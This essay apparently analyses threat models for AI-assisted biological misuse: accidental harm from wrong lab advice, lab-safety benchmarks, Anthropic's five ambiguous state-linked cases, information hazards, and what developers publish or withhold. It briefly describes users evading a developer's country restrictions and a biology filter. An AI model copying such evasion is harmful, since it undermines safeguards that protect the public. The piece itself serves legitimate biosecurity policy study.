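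Both reasons support a claim about the number of cases, though the centre gave no figure and acknowledged that it was still unclear how accidental misuse might happen. They are weaker evidence about the amount of harm. Accidents could make up nearly all cases but only half the expected injuries. This would be true if, each year, a thousand accidents injured one person each and there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that injured a million.

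In the centre's example, a model gives wrong advice. A user asks how to make something supposedly harmless and the product turns out to be toxic, or the model supplies a laboratory procedure that includes harmful substances. This danger comes from the model's mistakes, so better accuracy would reduce it. In most threat models, a more accurate AI system is more dangerous because it would help an attacker more.

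In its 2024 comment, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also warned that safety testing could cause accidents. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous output from a model before anyone else does. With a general language model, testers mostly look for information that experts already have. A biological AI model might produce a design that nobody has seen before, and an expert often cannot tell from the design alone whether it would be harmful. The center feared that developers would feel pressure to find out by experiment. A developer that did so could accidentally create the hazard it was trying to rule out.

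The centre's remedy is to test with a safe proxy, a harmless stand-in that demands similar skills. NIST's second draft also favours proxies for the most dangerous work, on the grounds that organisations "typically find" them valuable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to advise outright against realistic versions of these tests, because they could cause an accident and their written procedures could become a guide for someone else.

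This caution weakens the evidence, because NIST regards laboratory tests that closely match the real task as the most reliable evidence of what a model can do. A developer that uses harmless proxies has to argue that success with them predicts success with the dangerous version. Accepting weaker evidence seems reasonable for work that could start an epidemic.

### What changes in the risk model

Accidents have no attempt rate, because nobody sets out to have one. A formula for accidents caused by wrong advice, comparable to the GovAI formula for attacks, might be:

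**Expected accidents per year = N × Q × W × U × H**

- N is the number of people who consult AI about hands-on biological work.
- Q is the number of questions each of them asks in a year whose answers affect safety.
- W is the share of answers that are wrong in a way that matters.
- U is the share of those errors that nobody catches in time.
- H is the chance that an uncaught error harms someone.

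Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people each ask ten such questions a year and 2 percent of the answers are wrong. That makes 200,000 wrong answers. If the people asking or their colleagues catch 95 percent of these, 10,000 go unnoticed. If one in a thousand of those harms somebody, there are ten accidents a year.

The marginal risk depends on what these people would have done without AI. If they would have asked a colleague or searched the internet, and 3 percent of those answers would have been wrong, the same arithmetic gives 15 accidents a year, so AI has prevented five. But people may check a fluent answer less carefully. If they catch only 90 percent of the AI model's errors, there are 20 accidents a year, five more than without AI, even though the model is more accurate than the sources it replaced.

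The accidental model has no attempt rate, which is the largest quantified source of uncertainty in the deliberate model. A developer can estimate some of the inputs that replace it by checking its own records for how often people ask about laboratory work and having experts review a sample of the answers. The last two inputs are harder to estimate because they depend on what happens after the chat ends.

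Far more people could cause an accident than might attempt an attack. Anyone doing practical work, including students and hobbyists, can make mistakes as often as every week. Most of them work with ordinary materials, so the typical accident would be far less severe than the epidemics in Righetti's model.

Most people who misuse a model by accident have no reason to conceal their work. They ask under their own names and explain what they are doing, so the model often has enough context to detect a problem, and they would welcome a correction. Some may become less open after an accident if they fear losing their jobs.

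Deliberate and accidental misuse also face different barriers. Cost, suppliers' checks on customers and the fear of being caught hinder attackers. A careless researcher already has the premises, the materials and permission to use them, so preventing an accident depends on training, supervision, containment and review by a safety committee. AI could weaken both kinds of barrier by removing the need for a colleague who might have refused to help an attacker or noticed an honest researcher's mistake.

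Safeguards that work against one kind of misuse can fail against the other. A warning that a procedure is dangerous could prevent an accident but would not deter someone who intends harm. Refusing to answer a question about doing something hazardous works against both. But if a broad filter also blocks questions about handling a material safely, an honest user loses useful advice and may guess. A developer that counts only the attacks a filter might prevent will miss this drawback.

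The two risks also call for different tests. Tests for deliberate misuse try to get a model's best performance, often with its safeguards off. To study accidents, evaluators would need to give ordinary users the ordinary product and count the errors they accept. The incorrect advice that models gave in the 153-person laboratory trial is some evidence of this kind. Such errors may protect the public by hindering an attacker, but they may also endanger people if a student follows the advice.

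### Laboratory accidents and their disputed rates

Accidents in biological laboratories predate AI, and many begin with a mistaken belief that something is safe. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an unproven method to kill dangerous bacteria, assumed it had worked and passed the samples to colleagues who worked with less protection. Dozens of people needed monitoring or preventive treatment, though none fell ill. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant that failed to sterilise its waste, and more than 10,000 people became infected. A confident wrong answer from an AI model could lead someone to the same kind of false belief.

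How often accidents happen depends on what counts as one. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss, and Release Reports in the United States*, examined seven years of reports from laboratories registered to hold the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins. They found 727 reports, about a hundred a year, and 11 infections, fewer than two a year. No one died, and there were no outbreaks because none of the infections spread to other people.

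The disagreement is much larger when analysts estimate the chance of a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre used US infection records to estimate the risk from research on highly transmissible viruses. They wrote in the journal *mBio* that one high-containment laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose experiments were part of the controversy, replied in the same journal that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

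Much of the gap comes from how the two sides treated precautions. Fouchier multiplied his risk estimate by a separate reduction for each measure, such as vaccinating staff and isolating anyone exposed. This is correct only if each precaution works equally well when the others have failed. A badly run laboratory may neglect several at once, and Fouchier's figure would then be much too low. Lipsitch and Inglesby had the opposite problem, because they applied an average from many laboratories to a few with unusually strict rules.

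Worldwide records are even less complete. Blacksell and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Microbe*, searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and 16 pathogen escapes. No international system requires laboratories to report accidents, so the real numbers are probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

These records are good evidence that trained people in regulated laboratories make dangerous mistakes, but poor evidence of how often AI users would. Someone who takes up laboratory work because AI makes it seem manageable might have more accidents than a professional, but would probably handle less dangerous material. No publicly known biological accident seems to have been traced to an AI model's advice, but this is weak reassurance because investigators might not think to ask whether AI was used.

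### Tests of AI advice on laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models and found that none scored above 70 percent at identifying laboratory hazards. The models did better in biology than in chemistry. Zhou and colleagues worry about an "illusion of understanding", in which a fluent answer leads researchers to trust a model more than they should. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models identify hazards.

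*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that gives somewhat newer models a harder task. It uses photographs of real laboratory scenes, taken from a robot's point of view, and 164 tasks based on US workplace safety standards. The models had to spot what was unsafe, explain what might go wrong and plan what to do. In the most dangerous scenes, the right plan was to refuse.

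| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Overall safety score on open-ended questions | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| Average score for plans | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Plans that passed | 85.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score of any OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model in the test, but it trailed people by much more on the open-ended questions than on the multiple-choice ones. The model can see what to look for in a list of options, but it would have no such list in a real laboratory. The last two rows suggest another weakness of average scores, which is that a plan can be mostly right and still omit the step that prevents an injury. GPT-5.2's plans scored almost as well as people's, yet far fewer of them passed.

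OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed. The test also concerns robots that act on their own plans, which is different from advising a person who can look around the room. Sun and colleagues provide evidence about how often models make mistakes, but the formula also requires the share of mistakes that users miss. No public study seems to have measured that share among working biologists. Results from the 153-person trial suggest it could be high for beginners.

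### Five cases that Anthropic could not classify

An analyst can usually tell a careless student from a self-declared terrorist, but it is harder to classify skilled people whose work could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The five biological cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were of this harder kind. In each, scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported developing biological weapons.

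Three cases concerned pathogens and two concerned toxins. All the users had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on certain countries. Claude gave them different amounts of help. In one case, Anthropic judged that this was mainly clerical help with planning and analysis. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

Anthropic looked at the content of the work, the institution behind it and the efforts to conceal it. Each kind of evidence was ambiguous:

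- Content. The same research could lead to a vaccine or treatment, or to a more dangerous pathogen or toxin. In the toxin cases the researchers described mostly medical aims.
- Institution. One project was due to take place at a military research institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. Other projects had state funding, as much ordinary science does.
- Concealment. The users had hidden where they were, which anyone in a restricted country would have to do. One also asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

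In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, could not tell whether anyone intended to turn the project at the military institute into a weapon. Klein still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work. The company chose caution because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences.

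Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified. In the two toxin cases, it said it did so because the users had broken its rules on supported countries. Anthropic could therefore act without deciding what the research was for, so the bans are not evidence that the research was hostile.

The automatic filter that screens biology questions could not determine the users' intent either. In two of the pathogen cases, it blocked the most worrying requests or confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models. In the other three, the work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists doing new research. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

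Anthropic said it was withholding the names of the institutions and countries and the specific agents and techniques, though some of its case descriptions are more detailed than that suggests. One reason was to protect the scientists, who may be innocent and could be harmed if identified. Because of the omissions, outsiders cannot check whether the company judged the cases correctly.

The five cases were examples from a larger body of activity. In a 30-day review of use linked to adversarial states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, some with "notable dual-use potential". The company read its findings as evidence that state actors of concern routinely get round its controls to do dual-use research, but said the findings did not show an imminent threat made worse by Claude.

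### Koblentz's objections and other readings

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disputed how much anyone could infer from the cases. The physician Céline Gounder published his comments in *Anthropic report* (2026) on the day Anthropic released its findings.

Koblentz called biological research "multi-use" because it serves civilian science, commerce and defence as well as attack. The pathogens in the cases already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so he did not consider studying them suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases, partly to protect its own troops.

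Koblentz's third objection was that hidden access, though it can be a sign of a weapons programme, could equally mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity similarly told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the help their American and European colleagues already had.

An example with invented figures shows why this objection matters. Suppose that one in every 100 dual-use projects serves a weapons programme, and that 90 percent of those projects hide their access. If half of the legitimate projects also hide it, a hidden project has only about a 2 percent chance of being hostile. If only 1 percent of legitimate projects hide it, the chance is nearly half. In a country where nobody can use Claude openly, every user has to hide, so concealment is almost no help in identifying the hostile ones.

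Koblentz said he would want to see the researchers' publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. Without these, he thought it impossible to say what connection, if any, the research had to such a programme. An AI company has some of this information, and an intelligence agency may have much more.

Two people who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought they gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to build pathogens.

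Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's account, which does not allege intent to harm. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. If so, before other evidence is considered, a project in one of those countries is more likely to be weapons work than the same project elsewhere. But that does not show that a particular scientist belongs to a weapons programme, since those countries also have many ordinary biologists. The published evidence better supports Koblentz's refusal to classify the cases.

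The 30-day review does not settle the disagreement. As Gounder notes, Anthropic did not identify the 35 efforts or say how many had notable dual-use potential. The review also lacks a comparison group. If a similar review of universities in friendly countries found the same proportion of dual-use work, that proportion would not be evidence of hostile intent. Anthropic could publish such a comparison without naming any projects.

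### Decisions that do not depend on intent

A developer often has to act before anyone knows what a user intends. If it thinks that helping one hostile project would be a thousand times as bad as blocking one legitimate project, it should block any project with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile. Nearly all the projects close to that threshold would be legitimate. Anthropic's caution and Koblentz's doubts are therefore compatible, because it can be sensible to block a project without having good reason to accuse the scientist.

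Under such a policy, blocked researchers may lose months of work on a vaccine, or turn to another company's model with weaker safeguards. A developer that blocks a lot of legitimate work needs a way for honest users to prove who they are, which is the practical argument for trusted-user programmes.

These programmes could also help prevent accidents if they included questions about safety. Checking a user's identity and employer mainly guards against hostile strangers. Asking whether a safety committee has approved the work, and whether the laboratory has suitable containment, would also reveal well-meaning users who aren't equipped to do the work safely. Neither check would do much against a covert weapons programme inside a respectable institution.

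For the most dangerous research, intent may matter less than it seems. Anthropic said the work in one of the pathogen cases could lead to damaging laboratory accidents and to knowledge that others might misuse. The project would therefore belong in a threat model even if every scientist involved had good intentions. Inglesby credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases but pointed out that no US policy had required it to look. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Such a review could examine the consequences of a model's help without first establishing anyone's motives.

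Intent matters more in deciding what to do about a person. A careless researcher needs training or supervision, while police may need to investigate a hostile one. Treating a careless researcher as hostile could ruin the career of someone who meant no harm, and would discourage others from reporting their mistakes. A company that has seen only a user's conversations is poorly placed to make that decision alone.

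## Why might the details of a threat model be withheld?

A developer or government agency might withhold the details of a threat model because they could help attackers as well as defenders find the greatest dangers. NIST's draft guideline suggests that organisations consider publishing their general method and broad categories of actor, but perhaps share detailed scenarios and their risk estimates only with a limited group. The reasons for this caution come from a small literature on the harm true information can do and from two publication disputes in biology that predate today's AI models.

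### Instructions, ideas, attention and collected facts

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as a blueprint or instructions. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try it. For a similar reason, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that proving a suspected weakness in practice may add to the hazard created by describing it.

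An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm for one that works, and anyone who points to the most potent few shortens that search. Bostrom also noted that presentation can matter, since a vivid account may affect a reader in ways that dry prose would not.

Harmless facts can become harmful when somebody collects them. Bostrom's typology has no separate entry for this, but *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) comes closer by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece does little harm while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find does the most. For example, a neighbour may know when a family goes on holiday, a locksmith what lock they have, and a cleaner where they keep their jewellery. None of these facts is much use to a burglar alone,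 but a note containing all three would be.

### Why a good threat model is a special case

A threat model gathers facts about possible misuse in one place and identifies the scenarios that deserve the most attention. The facts may all come from public sources, but those sources do not contain the model's ranking of scenarios.

Suppose an attacker has 20 ideas, only one of which could work, and needs a month to check each one. Checking them in random order would take ten and a half months on average. A reliable list that put the workable idea in the first two would cut the average to a month and a half. If most would-be attackers give up within a few months, as Righetti estimated, many who would have abandoned the longer search would finish the shorter one.

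Better threat models are therefore more hazardous to publish. A careless one with a mistaken ranking might waste an attacker's time. However, defenders and attackers do not want exactly the same information. A defender may rank a scenario highly because thousands of people could attempt it, which does not matter to one person choosing a plan. A good threat model also describes the barriers, and an honest account of the difficulty could deter some would-be attackers.

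### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping a detail secret rests on four premises:

1. The detail would give an attacker something they lack.
2. Some attacker would find it and use it.
3. Defenders would lose less from secrecy than attackers would.
4. Secrecy would last long enough to matter, despite leaks and independent rediscovery.

It makes more sense to judge each passage separately than the document as a whole, because all four reasons for withholding details may apply to one paragraph of a threat model while none applies to an entire chapter.

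### What is already public

A threat model may contain a ranking or synthesis that exists nowhere else, so withholding it can keep back something new even if the underlying facts are available to anyone who looks. The availability of those facts is the usual objection to withholding details. It does have force against withholding single facts, and Lewis and colleagues accept much of it. They count information as high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available.

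How much a published detail raises the risk also depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a project needs four pieces of information and an outsider has a one in ten chance of finding each. The outsider's chance of finding all four is one in 10,000, and publishing one of them raises it to one in 1,000. For someone who already has the other three, publishing the fourth raises the chance from 10 percent to 100 percent. Both are tenfold increases, but the first adds 0.09 percentage points and the second adds 90.

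A threat model does not contain everything an attacker lacks. According to Lewis and colleagues, the hardest piece to acquire may be the practical skill of performing a technique, which scientists seldom write down. Stating that a task requires this skill does not supply it. They add that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for another resource that attackers are short of.

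### Whether attackers would read it

Capable adversaries may not need a published threat model. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably know it already or could work it out. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easily discovered insight is risky, because many of them would not have found it on their own. It is therefore more plausible that publication would help the lone individuals in Righetti's model than a state weapons programme.

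Some historical evidence suggests that attackers pay attention to what defenders fear. Lewis and colleagues cite two cases. When governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that Western powers thought the weapons useful and began its own programme. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

Both cases are a problem for the approach of publishing a threat model's outline without its details. Japan and al-Qaeda responded to publicly expressed worry, which redaction leaves in place, and neither needed a technical document. The cases support Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, but they are a reason to talk less about the whole subject, which would be hard to reconcile with public decisions about AI.

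An author might also rely on most attackers not bothering to read a long, technical document. Lewis and colleagues list specialist jargon as a possible compromise between openness and secrecy, but warn that this protection may not last as science becomes more accessible. Language models have weakened it further because they can summarise a long technical report in plain words.

### What defenders lose

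Secrecy can hinder defence against a threat, as it did in a 2013 case. Researchers believed they had found a new form of a toxin that existing treatments could not neutralise. They published their findings without its genetic sequence so as not to help anyone make it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing treatment did work, so the secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake about how dangerous the toxin was.

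The third premise is most plausible when the people who can act on a detail are few and easy to identify. If one company can fix a weakness, a private message to that company achieves most of what publication would. The premise is less plausible when nobody knows who might have the solution, or when many institutions would have to change what they do. Unlike a private message, publication can also put pressure on those who are slow to act. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the analysis.

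Once defenders have fixed a weakness, a description of it is of little use to an attacker, so a short delay in publishing until the fix is made may serve everyone. But many weaknesses in a society's defences against disease would take years to fix, so a promise to publish afterwards may amount to permanent secrecy.

### Leaks, rediscovery and the allure of secrets

A restricted threat model is more likely to leak as more people gain access to it. If each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18 percent with 20 readers and 87 percent with 200. A restricted version is also an attractive target for theft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to add that anyone who shares such material with a limited group should protect it with appropriate cybersecurity, since it would be "highly concentrated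 sensitive information."

Trying to suppress information can backfire by drawing attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the attempt comes late, because a public dispute over whether to release something publicizes it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. An author can avoid most of this risk by quietly leaving the passage out of the first draft.

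Withholding a detail can help even if others would eventually work it out. If that would take them five years, defenders gain five years to prepare, provided they use the time. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an organisation that withholds something can release it later. Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it could do more harm than overestimating it. But that rule would justify hiding almost anything if applied without limit, and it can also delay the research that would resolve the uncertainty, as the toxin case shows.

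### The unilateralist's curse

Developers, government institutes, independent evaluators and academics all produce threat models, and several of them may reach the same sensitive conclusion. Any one of them can then make it public, so the decision doesn't rest with one person, as the argument so far has assumed.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each decide alone to publish the same information, too much gets disclosed, even if everyone is careful and well-meaning. Each person estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The cautious stay silent, but the information still becomes public if the most optimistic person publishes it.

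In the authors' model, *p* is the chance that one person mistakenly judges a harmful publication to be beneficial. If *N* people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 on some scale, and people's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16 percent chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance of publication rises quickly with the size of the group:

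| People who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Experts read the same papers and share assumptions, so their errors are not fully independent, and the true effect is probably smaller than in the table.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples also involves collected facts. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

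The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can block something. If publishing a passage would be worth +1, and five reviewers can each strike it out, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will do so by mistake. An organisation that gives its lawyers, its security staff and a government agency each a veto over a threat model should therefore expect to withhold too much.

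Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can pool their evidence before deciding, although pooling evidence about an information hazard may spread the dangerous material. They can also decide by majority vote, which, with five people and the figures above, would cut the chance of a mistaken publication from 58 percent to 3 percent. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine how such a vote would go. Alternatively, each person can require a higher estimated value before publishing. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should publish whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of two people should require at least 0.54 and each of four at least 1.

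The main objection is that many people whom history admires acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included the public might have favoured the leak. They also concede that where institutions already discourage independent action, the curse may have done good by offsetting that pressure. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more strongly, and observes that people often mention the curse to stop somebody else from acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. This fits the original model, in which people who allow for the curse can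 avoid much of the loss.

An organisation about to publish a detail of a threat model that others appear to have withheld should ask why it is missing from their work. They may have judged the hazard differently, or they may never have noticed the detail, in which case its absence is not evidence that it is dangerous.

### The 2005 food supply paper

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that mathematically modeled a terrorist attack on the American food supply. The case is the closest precedent for a dispute about a threat model, because the paper analyzed a possible attack and its consequences.

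In late May, days before the paper was due out, the US health department asked the journal not to publish it. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request "unprecedented". Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, described the paper as a road map for terrorists. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal held the paper back for about a month while the academy talked to officials, then published it with no substantive changes.

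Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial, which Reason's *Bioterrorism* excerpted at length. He argued that anyone could use a simple web search to find the information that might help a terrorist, and that open publication would bring in ideas for better defences from people whom nobody could identify in advance. He also warned that if only government contractors did such analysis, in secret, the government might badly overestimate or underestimate the danger. Scientists who had seen early copies were already preparing to challenge some of the paper's conclusions. Wein added that publicity would help the public put pressure on policy-makers who were slow to act.

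The department's spokesman, Marc Wolfson, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005) that harm might follow from "this information being packaged the way it was". Wolfson was objecting to the facts being brought together, and Alberts's point about web searches does not answer that objection. Alberts's other two arguments do, because in them he claims that the packaged analysis was useful to defenders in a way that scattered facts were not.

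The timing weakened the department's case. According to Fox News, Wein had met officials from the department, the White House and homeland security, as well as industry representatives, the previous autumn. He later sent the paper to a department official who had asked for it, heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. Early copies had circulated widely by the time the department requested secrecy, so withholding the paper could no longer have achieved much.

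During the month of private talks, the academy learned that the industry had improved its safety measures since the attacks of 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Secrecy about the defences had made the estimate too alarming, and the talks partly corrected it. No attack of this kind seems to have followed publication, but that is only weak evidence that the academy was right to publish, because such attacks are extremely rare anyway.

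The journal had reviewed the paper under a 2003 statement in which many journals promised to screen manuscripts for security concerns. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the episode showed the statement was not enough and that journals needed "real guidelines". A new federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), first met that same week, and Alberts suggested it use the paper as a case study.

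### The 2011–12 bird flu papers

The board faced a harder case six years later, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), all 23 board members recommended in December 2011 that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them.

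The board feared accidents as well as attacks. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that board members thought publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

The board could only advise and had no legal authority to control publication or require changes, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals nevertheless agreed to the redactions, but *Science* did so on the condition that the US government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them as part of their work.

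No such plan materialised. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to the people who needed them and no agency would take on the task. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 US presidential directive allowed the government to leave research open or classify it, "and nothing in between". Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in the open.

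In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. The following month, the board reversed itself after reviewing revised versions of both papers, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board's statement (NSABB, 2012) said that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. It added that international cooperation against pandemic flu depends on sharing information freely.

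Secrecy also allowed a misunderstanding to persist for months. The press and public thought that Fouchier's viruses were deadlier than his experiments had shown, and some board members seem to have thought so too. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reports that Fouchier did not feel free to correct the mistake while the paper was under review. The revised paper explained the experiments more clearly but contained no new data from them. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, suspected that the members would have voted against the papers again if they had come back unrevised.

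The US government accepted the board's new advice in April. By then, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later. The research had been publicly known in outline since September 2011, when Fouchier presented it at a conference.

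Redaction failed mainly because the third and fourth premises did not hold. Many of the defenders worked in other countries, the board had no way to reach them, and the decision came after the work was already finished and famous. In its final statement, the board said that publishing the details still raised concerns about misuse.

Redaction is more workable for an AI threat model than it was in the 2011 case. The organisations that need the details are mostly a few developers, government agencies and evaluators, and the author can decide what to withhold before anyone else has seen the document. The author would still have to arrange who may read the full version, and who will manage access to it, before removing anything from the public one, which nobody did in 2011.

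### Secrecy and accidents

Secrecy may hinder an attacker, but it can also endanger a careless user. Lewis and colleagues write that withholding information raises the risk of accidental misuse by well-meaning people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes the same point about AI developers, who may be less likely to cause an accident during testing if they have been told that one could happen.

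In 2001, researchers in Australia working on pest control published a paper about an animal virus that had become more dangerous than expected. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise try something similar without realising what it could produce. Critics replied that the paper could also guide someone who wanted such a result.

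A careless researcher needs to know that a type of work is dangerous, how to recognise the danger and when to stop, whereas an attacker needs to know how to make the work succeed. An author can therefore often publish the warning and leave out the method. This is difficult when the warning is itself the dangerous idea, because a sufficiently precise account of what to avoid also describes what an attacker could attempt.

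Openness does not always reduce accidents either. In 2011 the board worried that publicity would attract more laboratories to risky work. Suppose that ten laboratories a year would encounter a hazard without knowing about it, and that a published warning would stop nine of them but prompt 20 others to study the hazard deliberately. Publishing the warning would then reduce accidents only if a laboratory that knew about the hazard was less than 45 percent as likely to have an accident as one that did not.

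Warnings can be given without publishing a threat model. A laboratory's safety committee can warn researchers whose plans it reviews. An AI model can warn a user who has just described a risky step, when the warning is most useful, without revealing the rest of the threat model. A hostile user who described the same step would also see the warning, but would learn much less from it than from a ranked list of dangers.

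## What do developers, laws and journals publish, and what do they hold back?

Developers mostly publish how they assess biological risk and what they concluded, but hold back the detailed scenarios and test material. The clearest written version of this division is in NIST's draft guideline on misuse. Rules in California, New York and the European Union now also address some of what developers publish and withhold. One leading journal has tried letting approved scientists read material that is withheld from the public.

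### NIST's two lists

In Appendix D.1.2 of the draft, NIST advises organisations to decide case by case what to share after assessing a chemical or biological risk. It suggests consulting the US government about findings that may be sensitive, and gives examples of findings that are likely to be sensitive and findings that are not.

| May be useful to publish | May be better to share with a limited group |
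|---|---|
| The general framework for building scenarios or profiles | Detailed scenarios or profiles |
| Broad categories of actor | Risk estimates for specific scenarios, in numbers or in words |
| The dimensions considered in assessing capability, such as scientific expertise | New routes to harm that the assessment identified |
| The factors used to choose which scenarios matter most | Details of how someone might acquire an agent or cause harm with it |
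| The general approach to putting numbers on risk | Information about specific pathogens |
| How the organisation finds and organises its expert panels | |

NIST doesn't explain why it draws the line where it does, beyond weighing transparency against the danger of publicising something sensitive. One way to understand the division is that an organisation could write almost everything in the left-hand column before studying any scenarios, but most of the right-hand column only after analysing them. Readers of the left-hand material can learn how the analysts worked, and object that they forgot accidents or chose a poor baseline, without learning which scenario worried them most.

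Estimates belong on the right because several of them together form a ranking, even if nobody sorts them. A single estimate reveals less. Righetti's report for GovAI includes a full calculation for one narrow scenario, which would call for careful thought under NIST's wording, but it gives no comparable figures for other kinds of attack.

Readers can sometimes also work out a redacted figure from the figures that are published. Suppose a bank reports £10 million of fraud losses, £3 million of it by card and £1 million by cheque, and redacts the figure for the only other category. Any reader can calculate that it is £6 million. An organisation that publishes its total risk and most of the components has the same problem, so it has to check what readers could work out from the remaining numbers before it relies on a redaction.

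NIST leans further towards openness about the tests that feed into an assessment. It suggests that organisations report sample sizes, the time participants had, the experts' backgrounds, the tools a model could use, the number of runs and any conflicting results. Most of this is harmless to publish, and nobody can judge a finding of "no significant difference" without knowing how many people took part. NIST also suggests specifying the rubric that experts used to grade a model's answers, which is riskier because a detailed rubric for a harmful task describes what a good answer contains. An organisation could publish the headings under which experts gave marks, such as accuracy or completeness, and keep the specific criteria private.

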